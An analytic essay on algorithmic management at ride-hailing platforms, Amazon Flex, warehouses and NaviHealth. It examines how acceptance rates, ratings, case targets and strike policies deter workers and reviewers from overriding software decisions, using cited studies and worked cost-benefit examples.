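# How productivity metrics weaken human override in algorithmic management

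## What algorithmic management is and who can override it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do what managers do: assign work, give instructions, set times, evaluate, pay and discipline. A ride-hailing app does this when it matches a driver with a passenger, picks the route and closes the accounts of drivers whose ratings fall too low. A handheld scanner does it when it directs a warehouse worker to the next shelf and counts the items she picks in an hour. The OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) defines the term to cover any software that fully or partly automates the traditional tasks of human managers. The software need not involve artificial intelligence, so a fixed rule that blocks an account below a certain score would qualify.

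The term "algorithmic management" comes from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study of Uber and Lyft drivers by four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University. The researchers interviewed 21 drivers in 13 US cities, checked their accounts against interviews with 12 passengers, and read driver forums and company announcements. They used the term for "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional devices that support the software in practice. This definition covers acceptance thresholds and deactivation policies as well as the matching code. Algorithmic management let a few human managers in each city oversee hundreds of drivers, who had little direct contact with company staff.

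Wood (2021), in *Algorithmic Management*, a review for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, follows earlier work by Katherine Kellogg and colleagues and groups the functions of algorithmic management into direction, evaluation and discipline. Direction covers what to do, in what order and how fast. Evaluation covers ratings, rankings and counts. Discipline covers rewards and punishments, from first pick of the best shifts to loss of the account. Wood reserves the term "algorithmic management" for systems that perform all three functions at once, and found them fully in place only at ride-hailing and delivery platforms and at logistics firms such as Amazon. This narrower definition suits the study of overrides because a worker who departs from an instruction has most to fear when the software that issued it also records the departure and attaches a consequence. Such workers also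 receive many instructions. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is Algorithmic Management Too Controlling?*, Lindsey Cameron estimates that a driver who completes a dozen rides in a shift has more than a hundred interactions with the algorithm.

Counts are much higher under broader definitions. The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* summarises a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers. In the United States, 90% reported that their firms had at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure averaged 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and was 40% in Japan. Tools that sanction poor performance were far rarer, at 14% across the six countries, so the overall figures are a poor guide to how many workers face a penalty for disobeying software.

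### The metrics

A gig worker's acceptance rate is the share of offered jobs that she accepts. According to *Understanding acceptance and cancellation rates*, Uber's guide for drivers and couriers, the company calculates it over the last 100 requests sent only to her. Refused requests and requests that time out count equally against the rate. Uber sets its requirements city by city. If a city required 85% for some reward, a driver there could refuse up to fifteen of every hundred requests, for any reason, and still qualify. Some women drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed turned down male passengers without photographs at night, and these refusals lowered their rate like any other.

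The cancellation rate is the share of accepted jobs that the worker then cancels, again over a window of 100. For this rate, Uber tries to exclude cancellations that were not the driver's fault, such as when a passenger never appears, and a footnote adds cancellations for safety. Both rates affect a driver's tier in the company's rewards scheme and possibly her access to promotions. According to Uber's *Driver access to the platform* (2023), a set of slides for Minnesota, neither causes a driver to lose her account. In 2015 Lee and colleagues described deactivation, the suspension or closure of the account, as a possible result of low acceptance, so this penalty seems to have softened. Couriers have less latitude. Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2025) treats couriers as committing fraud if they accept deliveries without meaning to complete them and cancel an unusually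 high number.

Customer ratings are the stars or thumbs that customers give after a job. Uber averages a US driver's last 500 ratings, and a driver who falls below her city's minimum can lose access to the platform. A one-star rating in place of a five-star one lowers an average of 500 ratings by less than 0.01 stars, but lowers an average of 25 by 0.16. Wood, citing earlier US research, reports that some drivers received deactivation notices based on their last 25 or 50 trips.

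On-time delivery records whether a parcel or meal reached the customer by the promised time. It is part of the score in Amazon Flex, a programme in which people deliver Amazon parcels in their own cars. The app compares drivers' recent record with the programme's expectations and places them in one of four standings: Fantastic, Great, Fair or At Risk (Amazon, 2024). The record also includes punctual arrival at the depot, completed deliveries and customer feedback.

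Warehouses also use two other numbers, the rate and recorded idle time. The rate is the number of items or tasks per hour that the employer expects of a worker. In an Italian Amazon warehouse that Wood describes, the scanner logged each worker's picks per hour, and managers could compare that figure with a target based on earlier pick rates. Recorded idle time is a gap in scanning. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) describes Amazon's indicator, which flags any period of ten minutes or more in which a worker's scanner is inactive. The CNIL, France's data protection authority, held the indicator illegal, partly because workers might have to justify every interruption, and fined Amazon's French logistics company €32 million for this and other breaches. According to SecurityWeek, Amazon replied that it used the indicator to catch supply problems and would lengthen the threshold to 30 minutes.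 In December 2025 France's highest administrative court held the indicator lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, though it agreed that Amazon had kept the data for too long, according to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring*.

A gap in scanner data shows that a worker stopped scanning, but not why. Most of these metrics have the same limitation to some degree, so an override made for a good reason can be recorded the same way as a lapse.

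### Three kinds of override

An override is any human act that sets aside the system's instruction or decision. The worker, a manager, or someone reviewing an appeal can override the system, but their positions differ considerably.

| Override | Who acts | When | On which decision | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker deviation | The worker who receives the instruction | During the job, sometimes within seconds | A route, a job offer or a pace of work | The worker, through her score, job offers or account |
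| Manager override | A supervisor, dispatcher or other operator | Before the decision takes effect | A warning, a lost shift, a dismissal or a fresh instruction | The manager, in time and in blame for a mistake; the worker, if nobody steps in |
| After-the-fact review | A reviewer, usually on the worker's appeal | Once the decision has taken effect, often days later | A penalty already in force, such as deactivation | The worker, who gathers evidence and may lose income meanwhile; the reviewer, in time |

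In *Between the Algorithm and a Hard Place* (2023), the sociologist Diana Enriquez, who has interviewed platform workers, imagines a driver for Uber and Amazon Flex. The app routes the driver down a street she knows is hazardous. It tracks her position, and other drivers have told her that straying too far from the route can bring a warning and a strike, and that enough strikes end the job.

The driver has to decide at the wheel whether to follow the route, and either choice can leave her worse off. If she leaves it, which is a worker deviation, her car stays intact, but a few days later an automated email may tell her that a passenger marked her down for taking a longer way, or that the company needs to check whether she delivered her last parcel. If she follows it, she may damage the car, and because she is responsible for its upkeep, the repair may cost her more than she made on the trip.

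Her fear of a strike rests partly on hearsay. Amazon's guide to standings and its deactivation policy for Flex don't mention departures from the suggested route, but both mention late delivery, which a detour can cause, and both give weight to how customers see the service. The detour could therefore count against her even if she breaks no published rule against detours. When she chooses, her belief about the penalty matters as much as the rule, because she has no time to look anything up.

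Suppose next that the software has flagged her detour and is about to issue the warning. A supervisor who rang her and heard about the road could cancel the warning, which would be a manager override. Better still, a dispatcher could approve another road while she was still driving. Wood cites a German study in which the meal-delivery firms Deliveroo and Foodora employed dispatchers who watched riders and orders in real time and dealt with problems.

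Enriquez's driver often has nobody in that position. Enriquez and fellow sociologist Janet Vertesi call this "automation by omission". According to the summary of their work in Equitable Growth's *Automated and algorithmic management is already here*, platforms automate key parts of middle managers' work, while some managerial decisions fall to the workers.

On Wood's scale of automation, a system under conditional automation needs a human response at certain points, and Wood puts warehouses and delivery fleets such as Amazon's roughly at this level. Under high automation, the system runs without a human response, although a manager can still step in. Uber and Deliveroo are closer to this level. Under full automation, which Wood considered a long way off, nobody could step in. Managers at Uber can therefore still override the system, but its ordinary operation does not require them to, so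 an override happens only if somebody notices the case and decides to spend time on it.

That person also risks cancelling a correct warning, since the driver may in fact have been padding the trip. In the OECD survey, 28% of managers who used these tools reported unclear accountability for wrong decisions, more than reported any other problem. The figure does not show that this kept them from overriding the software.

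If Uber deactivates the driver, she can only seek review after the fact. In Colorado, Uber gives drivers 30 days to appeal, accepts a written account and recordings such as dashcam video, and commits to answering within 14 days unless circumstances outside its control require longer. Her appeal would depend on why she took the detour, because Uber lists "deliberately increasing the time or distance of a trip" as an example of fraud. A detour around a dangerous road can look the same on a map as one taken to raise the fare, and dashcam video would not show the road she avoided.

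A successful appeal restores her account, but she may have gone two weeks or more without that income, and the policy mentions no compensation. She can appeal only after deactivation. Uber excludes some ratings that reflect things beyond a driver's control, but the Colorado procedure offers no appeal against a warning, which is what she was worrying about when she saw the road. Lee and colleagues found an earlier, informal kind of review, in which drivers who had refused a request for what they thought was a good reason emailed the company to ask that the refusal not count against them. They often got no reply.

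### Permission and use

On paper, drivers may put safety first. Amazon's Flex policy requires them to obey traffic and safety laws and to tell the company immediately about anything that impairs their ability to deliver safely. The same policy also requires them to deliver on time, and it has no rule for when safety and punctuality conflict.

A permission of this kind is worth having and may protect her in a later dispute, but she may not be able to act on it. An override is usable only if a person can carry it out in the time available, without an expected personal loss that outweighs the reason for it. Lack of time alone can make an override unusable. The drivers in the 2015 study could refuse any request, but they had 15 seconds to decide, and one complained that the app's map was zoomed in too closely on the pick-up point for anyone who didn't already know the area.

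Override can also fail because of what a worker stands to lose by using it. Wood describes an Australian study of riders for Deliveroo and Uber Eats who could take a different route from the one the app recommended. They knew the company was monitoring them, and riders who headed the wrong way or exceeded the estimated time received calls or text messages. A rider with a good reason might well ignore a sanction as mild as a call, but a strike towards deactivation is harder to ignore, particularly for someone who needs the work to pay her bills.

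The distinction also applies to the people who review decisions, including an overseer, the person an organisation assigns to human oversight under the EU's AI Act. Uber said in its Minnesota slides that the "vast majority" of its decisions on account access involve human review. Under data protection guidance that Wood summarises, reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation and should not apply it routinely. That authority is still a form of permission, and a reviewer who has it may not have time to look into a case, or may find that disagreement counts against her.

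An override can be usable even if using it carries some loss, because the test compares the loss with the reason for overriding. A driver who expects the suggested route to wreck a tyre may accept a warning that would deter one who merely prefers another street, and a company has grounds for discouraging the second detour. Refusals and cancellations also make other people wait, as Uber points out to its drivers. The troubling case is a worker or manager who has a good reason to intervene and the right to do so, but complies because of how intervening would affect their metrics. The question is whether metrics stop people from using overrides they are still allowed to use.

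## When an override is allowed but costs too much to use

A worker or reviewer who is free to overrule the software still has to decide whether it is worth her while. She overrides when her expected gain exceeds her expected cost:

q·b > t + p·L

Here q is the probability she assigns to the system being wrong, and b is what she herself gains by correcting it. The terms that weigh against overriding are t, the time and effort it takes; p, the chance that it brings a penalty; and L, the size of that penalty. The gain, the effort and the penalty need a common unit, such as dollars. Few people do this calculation, especially while driving, but it helps to separate the things that a metric or a policy can change. For instance, a stricter rule on detours raises p, and a form that the reviewer must fill in raises t.

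Both probabilities are her own estimates, which may be wrong. The penalty term counts only the risk that overriding adds. If the suggested route is jammed and will make her late anyway, a detour that takes just as long adds no risk to her on-time score.

A reviewer's own gain b from an override is usually smaller than the total benefit B, which includes what customers, the public and the firm gain from the correction. Suppose she restores the account of a courier whom the software wrongly deactivated. The courier gets her income back and the platform keeps a reliable worker, but the reviewer earns the same as before and has spent part of her day on one case. The firm could reward her for good reversals, but it would need some other way to know which deactivations were wrong. Concern for the courier and professional pride also count towards b, but few people weigh a stranger's loss as heavily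 as their own.

Some overrides are therefore worth making although nobody in a position to make them will do so:

q·b < t + p·L < q·B

This condition counts the whole penalty as a loss to society. That overstates the loss and so favors penalties, because much of what a deactivated driver loses goes to the drivers who take over her jobs. Any harm the override does to other people, such as a late parcel, must first be subtracted from q·B.

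Sometimes b is larger than B, as when a driver pads a trip to earn a higher fare at the passenger's expense. A penalty that stops her does some good, but it can also deter a driver who is avoiding a dangerous street.

### Two illustrative examples

The numbers in both examples are invented. In the first, an app sends a driver down a hazardous street. She sees a 2% risk of $800 damage to her car, so avoiding the street is worth $16 to her. She also believes that leaving the route carries a 10% chance of a strike. A strike would raise her risk of losing her account, which is worth $4,000 to her, by 5 percentage points. The expected cost of a strike is therefore $200, and a 10% chance of one costs her $20 on average. That is more than the $16 she would save by avoiding the street, so she stays on the route even if the detour adds no time.

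Suppose the street also carries a 2% risk of $5,000 harm to others, such as cyclists. Avoiding it is now worth $116 in total and costs the driver $20, so leaving the route is right unless the delay costs other people more than $96. The driver stays because $100 of the benefit goes to others. If the two risks are always equal, she leaves only when each exceeds 2.5%, although leaving is worthwhile for everyone combined once each exceeds about 0.34%.

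Small changes would reverse her decision. She would leave the road if the chance of a strike fell below 8%, or if she gave the harm to others just over 4% of the weight she gives her own losses. Many drivers surely care more than that. But even a driver who gave that harm full weight would stay on the road if her account were worth more than $23,200 to her, which is possible for someone who lives on this work. Dependence on the app raises L, so the same strike policy deters some drivers much more than others.

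In the second example, a reviewer has 480 minutes and a target of 80 cases. Confirming an automated decision takes her 4 minutes, while reversing one takes 20 because she has to gather evidence and write down her reasons. Confirming all 80 would take 320 minutes, and each reversal adds another 16, so she can reverse at most 10 and still meet the target. If 16 of the decisions are wrong, at least 6 of them will stand.

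More training would not let her reverse more than 10 wrong decisions, because the calculation already assumes that she recognises every one within the 4 minutes. Someone less skilled would waste some of the 10 reversals on decisions that were right. To reverse all 16 wrong decisions, she would have to work 96 minutes of overtime or finish only 56 cases. She could reverse them all and still meet her target without overtime if the target were lowered to 56 cases or a simpler procedure cut a reversal to 14 minutes.

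Unlike the driver, the reviewer faces a sudden increase in the burden of overriding at her eleventh reversal. The first 10 take effort but still let her meet her target. The eleventh makes her miss it, so she also risks whatever penalty the employer imposes.

### Errors made against a recommendation

A reviewer may also worry about being wrong, because wrongly reversing a good decision is her mistake alone, while a bad decision she confirms is also the software's mistake. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model decisions in which the decision-maker loses more from an error made against a recommendation than from the same error made in line with it.

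In their model, a principal designs an algorithm that recommends a safe or a risky action, and an agent decides after seeing the recommendation. In one example, a judge can jail a defendant (the safe action) or release him on bail (the risky one). The algorithm draws on a large database of past defendants, while the judge has heard this defendant answer questions in court, so each has information that the other lacks. The judge and the designer both assign a loss of c to jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, and a loss of h to releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear. But the judge bears an extra loss when her mistake went against the advice. This extra loss is d if the algorithm recommended jail and e if it recommended release.

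| Mistake | Cost to the designer | Cost to the judge if the algorithm recommended jail | Cost to the judge if the algorithm recommended release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailing someone who would have caused no trouble | c | c | c + e |
| Releasing someone who causes trouble | h | h + d | h |

A judge with no extra losses releases a defendant when she puts the probability of trouble at c/(c + h) or less. After a recommendation to jail, the extra loss lowers that threshold to c/(c + h + d). If c and h are both 1 and d is 2, the threshold falls from 50% to 25%. Suppose the judge has weighed the algorithm's advice as evidence and still puts the risk at 35%. She should release the defendant by the standard she shares with the designer, but the extra loss leads her to jail him.

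The larger the extra loss, the more closely the agent follows the recommendation and the worse her decisions become on average, because she relies less on what she alone knows. Decisions worsen most in hard cases, since a judge who is certain of the outcome has no reason to fear an error. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can even be worse than none, which can happen when the extra losses are very high and the algorithm has much less information than the person it advises.

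They trace the extra loss to two sources. The first is institutional. A bad outcome can bring an audit or a lawsuit, and a doctor who followed the algorithm can defend herself more easily. This blame is lopsided because nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released, or how well a rejected job applicant would have worked. The second source is psychological. People may treat the recommendation as a reference point and feel losses relative to it more strongly than gains. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, a mistake made against the recommendation feels twice as bad as the same mistake made with it. Reviewers might therefore still be too reluctant to disagree even if their employer abolished every penalty.

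The remedies in the model change the algorithm and leave the extra loss as it is. If judges are afraid to release against advice, the algorithm should recommend jail less often. McLaughlin and Spiess prove this for small extra losses and under some technical conditions. The designer can also add a neutral "don't know" answer for uncertain cases. If nobody blames the agent for a mistake after a neutral answer, a well-designed system with this option does at least as well as the human or the machine alone. If the algorithm displays a risk score, the designer can withhold middling scores. This loses information but can still improve decisions, because it leaves the agent free to use her own information. A navigation app could apply the same idea by showing two similar routes without marking either as the default.

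A strike for leaving the route does not quite fit McLaughlin and Spiess's main model, because the driver can receive it even if she was right about the road. They cover this case in an extension with a flat penalty for any deviation, the version closest to the decision rule above. Most of their conclusions still hold, but once the flat penalty exceeds the loss from the error, the agent follows a recommendation she knows is wrong.

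They also point out that the extra loss can improve decisions if the agent and the designer already disagreed about the mistakes, because it pulls the agent towards what the designer wants. A platform that suspects its drivers of padding trips could defend its penalties this way. Unlike the designer in the model, though, an employer sets many of the penalties itself and can lower them.

### Effort moves to what the employer measures

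Some employers unintentionally discourage overrides by rewarding something else. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Incentive pay for one task makes people work harder, but it also draws their attention away from the others. Piece rates can raise output at the expense of quality, and critics of test-based pay for teachers expect it to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking.

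Their simplest formal case is a contractor remodeling a home. The owner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless to the owner if the contractor neglects those entirely. The contractor will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and finds both kinds of effort equally tiring. Under these assumptions, any bonus for finishing on time moves all of his attention to speed, so the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if he doesn't mind risk. The result is extreme because the two kinds of effort are perfect substitutes for him. More generally, incentives for one task should be weaker when competing tasks are harder to measure.

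The benefit of correcting software is very hard to measure, because a harm avoided leaves no record. If the driver takes the detour and nothing happens, the data show a late parcel and no accident, just as they would if the street had been safe. The reviewer's statistics include her 80 cases but omit the 6 wrong decisions among them unless someone appeals. A firm that looked only at these figures would conclude that a reviewer who reversed nothing was its most efficient.

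Threshold targets are less harsh than piece rates in one respect, because a worker who is comfortably above the threshold has time for unmeasured work. This advantage disappears when the employer sets the threshold close to what people can manage, or keeps raising it.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also give a reason for strong incentives in gig work. In their model, a worker who owns her equipment may be too careful with it, in which case the best contract rewards output more strongly to offset this. Amazon Flex drivers use their own cars. The driver in the example already has a $16 stake of her own in avoiding the street, so a platform could reasonably push her somewhat towards punctuality. But her stake doesn't include the $100 risk to others unless the law or the platform adds it.

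Besides weakening incentives, an employer can redesign jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with strong incentives only in the first. In the reviewer's office, one person could confirm routine cases against a target and pass the doubtful ones to a colleague who has no target. If passing a case on takes 4 minutes, all 80 cases fit easily into the day. The colleague would then need over five hours for the 16 reversals, and the firm would pay for that time.

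### Other reasons why people leave a decision alone

People also fail to override for reasons that have little to do with what they would lose by doing so. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions. Her actions must make a difference (causal power), and she must know enough about the situation (epistemic access). She also needs self-control, which exhaustion or a very dull job can undermine, and intentions that fit the role. They distinguish "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, from options that are real but unattractive.

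Sometimes a person can override the system and knows that she should, but doing so would go against her own interests. In this scheme, the problem is then mainly with her intentions. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an overseer who has to file a report after each override, and who doesn't override when she thinks she could not explain her decision well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which builds on the four conditions, suggests that satisfying and motivating work could make good intentions more likely. That may help with indifference, but it would not give a conscientious reviewer more than the 480 minutes in an eight-hour shift.

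Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents from NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the US health insurer UnitedHealth. NaviHealth's algorithm predicts how many days an older patient will need in a nursing home. Case managers could press for a longer stay, but their performance goal for 2023 was to keep their patients' total days within 1% of the prediction, down from 3% the year before. If the algorithm predicted a total of 400 days for a group of patients, keeping one of them four days longer would use up the whole allowance unless others left early.

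Three former case managers told Ross and Herman that they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target, even when a patient needed the extra days. One had lost her job partly for missing it, so she was not a neutral witness, but the documents confirm that the target existed. UnitedHealth denied that it gave employees incentives to use the tool to deny care, and a NaviHealth spokesperson described the target as one of several performance measures. The complaint in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al* (2023), a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, also alleges that the company disciplined and dismissed employees who deviated from the algorithm. According to Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* (2026), the suit has survived a major challenge and forced the company to hand over internal information.

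The case managers knew what they would have done without the target, which is typical when overrides are allowed but penalized. In private, a worker in this position gives a different answer from the one she enters in the system. She is also likely to override more often once the employer reduces the penalty, even if the software, her information and her authority stay the same.

**Missing authority.** NaviHealth's case managers could only ask for a longer stay. The company's physician reviewers made the final decision, and the former employees said that most requests failed. Attempted overrides show whether a person lacks authority or is penalised for using it. She lacks authority if the decision stays the same, and is penalised if the decision changes but her score suffers. Both problems can occur together, as they apparently did at NaviHealth, and a tight target can have much the same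 effect as a limit on authority. *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues, 2024) analyses overseers who may change only a fixed share of an algorithm's recommendations. The reviewer with 80 cases can likewise reverse no more than one in eight, even though she has authority over all of them.

**Missing information.** Tschiatschek and colleagues also imagine an overseer at an employment service who decides which job seekers receive training. Even if she could predict everyone's job prospects perfectly, she could choose badly if nobody had told her whether the service wanted only to maximise employment or also to encourage certain groups to gain qualifications. If she makes the right corrections once she has this information, with the penalties unchanged, then the penalties were not what held her back.

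**Automation bias** is relying too much on a system's output even when there is no penalty for disagreeing. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were simulated and 12 of the 40 test cases contained a wrong one, so the figures do not carry over directly to a hospital. Unlike the NaviHealth case managers, the radiologists seem to have believed the output. To tell whether people believe the output or only defer to it, an employer can have them record their own judgement before they see it. If they reach the right answer alone and sincerely change their minds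 afterwards, the problem is bias, and lower penalties would do little to reduce it.

People who work with a system for long enough may lose the ability to notice its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, in which doctors' detection rate for adenomas, growths that can turn cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in examinations without AI after their clinics had introduced it. Evidence is still scarce, as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes. Employers can detect lost skill by testing people without the system or time pressure and comparing the results with their earlier performance. A reviewer who avoids overrides only because they hurt her productivity metrics should do as well as before. A worse result would not show whether the system or the metrics caused the decline, because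 a reviewer who rarely overrides decisions for fear of hurting her metrics also gets little practice in judging when she should.

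## Penalties for leaving the app's instructions in ride-hailing and Amazon Flex

An Uber driver who disagrees with the app can refuse a trip, cancel it after accepting, or take a different route. Uber penalises refusals and cancellations mainly through Uber Pro, its rewards programme, while a detour can hurt her only indirectly. Under the published rules, she usually loses some pay or priority but keeps her account, though drivers often fear worse penalties. Amazon Flex drivers have more reason to fear them, because late and missed deliveries count towards their standing with Amazon.

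### How Uber counts refusals, cancellations and detours

Under Uber Pro's current terms, Uber still calculates a driver's acceptance rate from her last 100 "exclusive" requests, which are sent to her alone (Uber, 2026). She can therefore ignore requests on Trip Radar, a list of nearby trips that several drivers can ask for, without lowering her acceptance rate.

Each new exclusive request pushes the oldest one out of the count. In the examples in Uber's guide to the two rates, a refusal that replaces an acceptance takes a driver from 85% to 84%, and she returns to 85% only when an acceptance replaces an old refusal. Accepting the next job may therefore not raise her rate. Today's refusal stays in the count until 100 more exclusive requests have arrived, which takes more than eight shifts at a dozen requests a shift. A single refusal affects new drivers more, because Uber starts to show their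 rate after 10 requests, when each refusal lowers it by ten points.

The cancellation rate includes Trip Radar trips once a driver has accepted them. Uber's guide is unclear about whether cancellations for safety count towards the rate. A footnote exempts them from the "cancellation fee calculation", but Uber may well mean the rate, since the guide deals with rates and not fees. A driver deciding whether to cancel on a passenger who frightens her can't be sure of that, and Uber warns in the same footnote that misusing the feature may affect her rate.

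Both rates help to decide her tier. Uber Pro has four: Blue, where every driver starts, then Gold, Platinum and Diamond. In New York City, Colorado, Washington state and Oregon, Uber still runs the original version of the programme, with these requirements:

| Measure | To reach Gold or above | To stay there |
|---|---|---|
| Star rating | At least 4.85 | At least 4.75 |
| Cancellation rate | At most 4% | At most 10% |
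| Acceptance rate | Set city by city | At least 75%, or 60% in Denver |

A driver in Seattle can keep her tier if she refuses no more than a quarter of her exclusive requests and cancels no more than a tenth of the trips she accepts. This encourages her to refuse a trip at the start instead of accepting it and cancelling later, which is better for passengers. But some reasons to cancel become clear only at the kerb, when she sees the passenger or the street.

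In the rest of the United States, Uber runs a new version of the programme and sets its requirements city by city. Drivers in Gold or above earn 5% more per trip on UberX and other standard rides than they would in Blue (in California the extra pay starts at Platinum). They also get a larger share of the requests sent to only one driver, and priority when several drivers ask for the same Trip Radar trip. Diamond drivers go to the front of the queue at some airports.

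Suppose her eligible trips would bring in $800 a week in Blue. Gold would add $40, so two weeks in Blue would cost her $80, plus whatever she lost by receiving fewer exclusive requests. She can lose this money only if a refusal takes her below the threshold, and even then Uber may let her keep her old tier for a limited period. These sums are small compared with the risk of an assault or a crash, so they should deter few drivers who have a serious reason to refuse a trip, but more of those who only have a doubt about it.

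A driver who drops to Blue may take a long time to regain her earlier status, because only exclusive requests count towards the acceptance rate and Uber sends Blue drivers proportionally fewer of them. An old refusal therefore takes longer to leave the count. However, when Uber announced the new programme in February, it said that it had reduced the acceptance and cancellation requirements for Gold (Uber, 2026).

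Lyft's rewards programme is similarly open only to drivers who meet goals for their rating, acceptance rate, cancellation rate and safety flags. Those with a high acceptance rate earn up to three points per dollar and can exchange the points for cash or gift cards. In California, a driver who falls below a goal has seven days to meet it again before losing access to the programme.

Uber told Minnesota officials in 2023 that neither rate leads to deactivation. But its February 2026 policy for Colorado lists accepting trips "without the intention to complete them" as fraud, for drivers as well as couriers. A driver might therefore still lose her account over a pattern of cancellations if Uber concluded that she had never meant to make the trips.

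Uber can also block drivers from some types of trips. *Uber Drivers Blocked from Airport Trips After High Cancellation Rates*, from the British drivers' news site DM News, describes a notice that barred a driver from airport trips for four weeks because of an "excessively high airport cancellation rate". The evidence is a single screenshot, but it is consistent with the Colorado policy, under which people can lose particular earning opportunities and keep the rest.

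Neither rate includes detours. Rao, Dalal and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rideshare Transparency* that Uber lets drivers navigate with other apps, such as Google Maps and Waze, so leaving the suggested route does not in itself break a rule. But the passenger may give the driver a lower rating, or Uber may suspect her of deliberately lengthening the trip. Couriers face a more direct risk, because Uber treats repeated deliveries that take much longer than the GPS estimate as fraud.

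Since August 2023, Uber has removed ratings that come with complaints about traffic, prices or a bad map. This protects a driver who follows the app's poor route better than one who avoids it, because a passenger who complains that the driver chose a longer route is blaming the driver, not the map.

Still, one such complaint does little harm. In Minneapolis and St Paul, where the minimum rating was 4.5 in 2023, a driver averaging 4.8 over 500 ratings would fall below it only after one-star ratings replaced 38 of her five-star ones. Uber would then suspend her until she took a course, and would close her account only if her rating stayed low over several more trips. She could lose her Gold tier after far fewer bad ratings. Under the original programme she needed 4.75 to keep it, and seven one-star ratings in place of five-star ones would take her below that.

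According to Uber's *Putting Fairness in the Driver's Seat* (2026), drivers can now also use the app to see reports about certain behaviour and reply before the company decides whether to deactivate them. In a sample screen, Uber invites drivers to mention details such as road hazards. A driver who had left a route to avoid a dangerous street could explain why while she still remembered it well. But Uber promises this notice only "whenever possible", so she cannot count on it when she chooses her route.

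### Penalties that drivers infer

Drivers act on what they think will happen, which may differ from the published terms. Rao and colleagues interviewed nine Uber and Lyft drivers in the north-eastern United States in late 2023. Each driver spent at least an hour and a half marking up printed screenshots of the Uber app, explaining what worried them and what they would change. The researchers chose the nine for the detail they could give, not to form a representative sample. To cover more drivers, the researchers also used a language model to find and sort complaints in about 65,000 posts and 1.4 million comments from two Reddit forums for drivers.

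One woman said that she hesitated over trips to certain neighbourhoods late at night, but would not cancel because she didn't want to damage her rating. This is the study's clearest case of a metric deterring an override, because she was allowed to cancel, had a reason to, and said the metric stopped her. The actual penalty may have been smaller than she feared, however. For a driver with a full count of 100 accepted trips, one cancellation raises the cancellation rate by at most one percentage point, so she would lose a tier only if she was already at the limit.

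She and another driver wanted Uber to stop counting cancellations made for safety during a ride, and she also wanted it to exempt cancellations on passengers with low ratings. An exemption would help the drivers with the best reasons to cancel, but Uber usually cannot check those reasons. A driver who cancels over a poor fare could also claim a safety concern, and a passenger's low rating may reflect other drivers' prejudice. Some refusals are wrong even when the driver sincerely feels unsafe. For example, Uber can remove drivers who turn away passengers with service animals, and it does not accept a general fear of animals as an excuse.

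A simpler solution is to allow every driver some cancellations without asking why. The 10% limit in the original programme already does this for drivers who are well below it. It helps less if a driver works mostly at night and has good reasons to cancel more often, because Uber holds her to the same limit.

Another of the nine drivers gave up choosing between requests and set the app to accept them all automatically, to protect his acceptance rate. Requests arrive while he is driving, drivers typically have less than ten seconds to respond, and a missed request counts as a refusal. Automatic acceptance let him keep his attention on the road, but it also committed him to some trips that paid very little for the distance. Two other drivers suggested that the app hold requests until the driver has stopped, which would remove the time pressure even if the penalty stayed the same.

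Drivers sometimes comply because they need the fares. One man picks up passengers at three in the morning in a neighbourhood where he thinks somebody might rob him, because he believes he would otherwise make no money. He would lose those fares by refusing even if Uber abolished the acceptance rate. Drivers on the same platforms respond differently to similar risks, and another driver leaves neighbourhoods he considers unsafe if the passenger doesn't respond within a couple of minutes.

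The Reddit data are weak evidence of how common any of this is. About 3% of the complaints about transparency (909 of 31,340) concerned dangerous multitasking and unsafe areas, but that is a share of complaints, not of drivers or trips. People who post on drivers' forums may also hold stronger opinions than most drivers. The figures also depend on how the language model sorted the complaints. Its labels matched human labels 74% of the time for broad themes and 82% for narrower ones.

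At the time of the interviews, drivers suspected a low acceptance rate led to less desirable trips, but could not prove it. One forum user believed drivers with high acceptance and few cancellations got better-paid rides. Uber's 2026 terms confirm part of this, because drivers in higher tiers receive more exclusive requests and better pay on many trips. Uber does not say that a refusal makes the next offer worse, or that the acceptance rate affects the quality of offers within a tier. A driver who believes either of these will comply more often than the published penalties alone would lead her to.

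Warnings can have the same effect. For *Beyond Riding*, Hsieh, Regan and colleagues (2025) held five online workshops with a total of 19 drivers and four with a total of 15 passengers to design games that would teach passengers about drivers' work. One driver mentioned a notice telling drivers to use the "last ride" setting only when they were on their last ride. Another said that people trying to feed a family won't risk their only source of income after seeing a warning like that.

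Neither driver reported that a platform had closed an account over the setting. The notice can still change behaviour, because it makes a penalty seem more likely and drivers have a lot to lose. Twelve of the 19 drivers said they needed the income for basic necessities.

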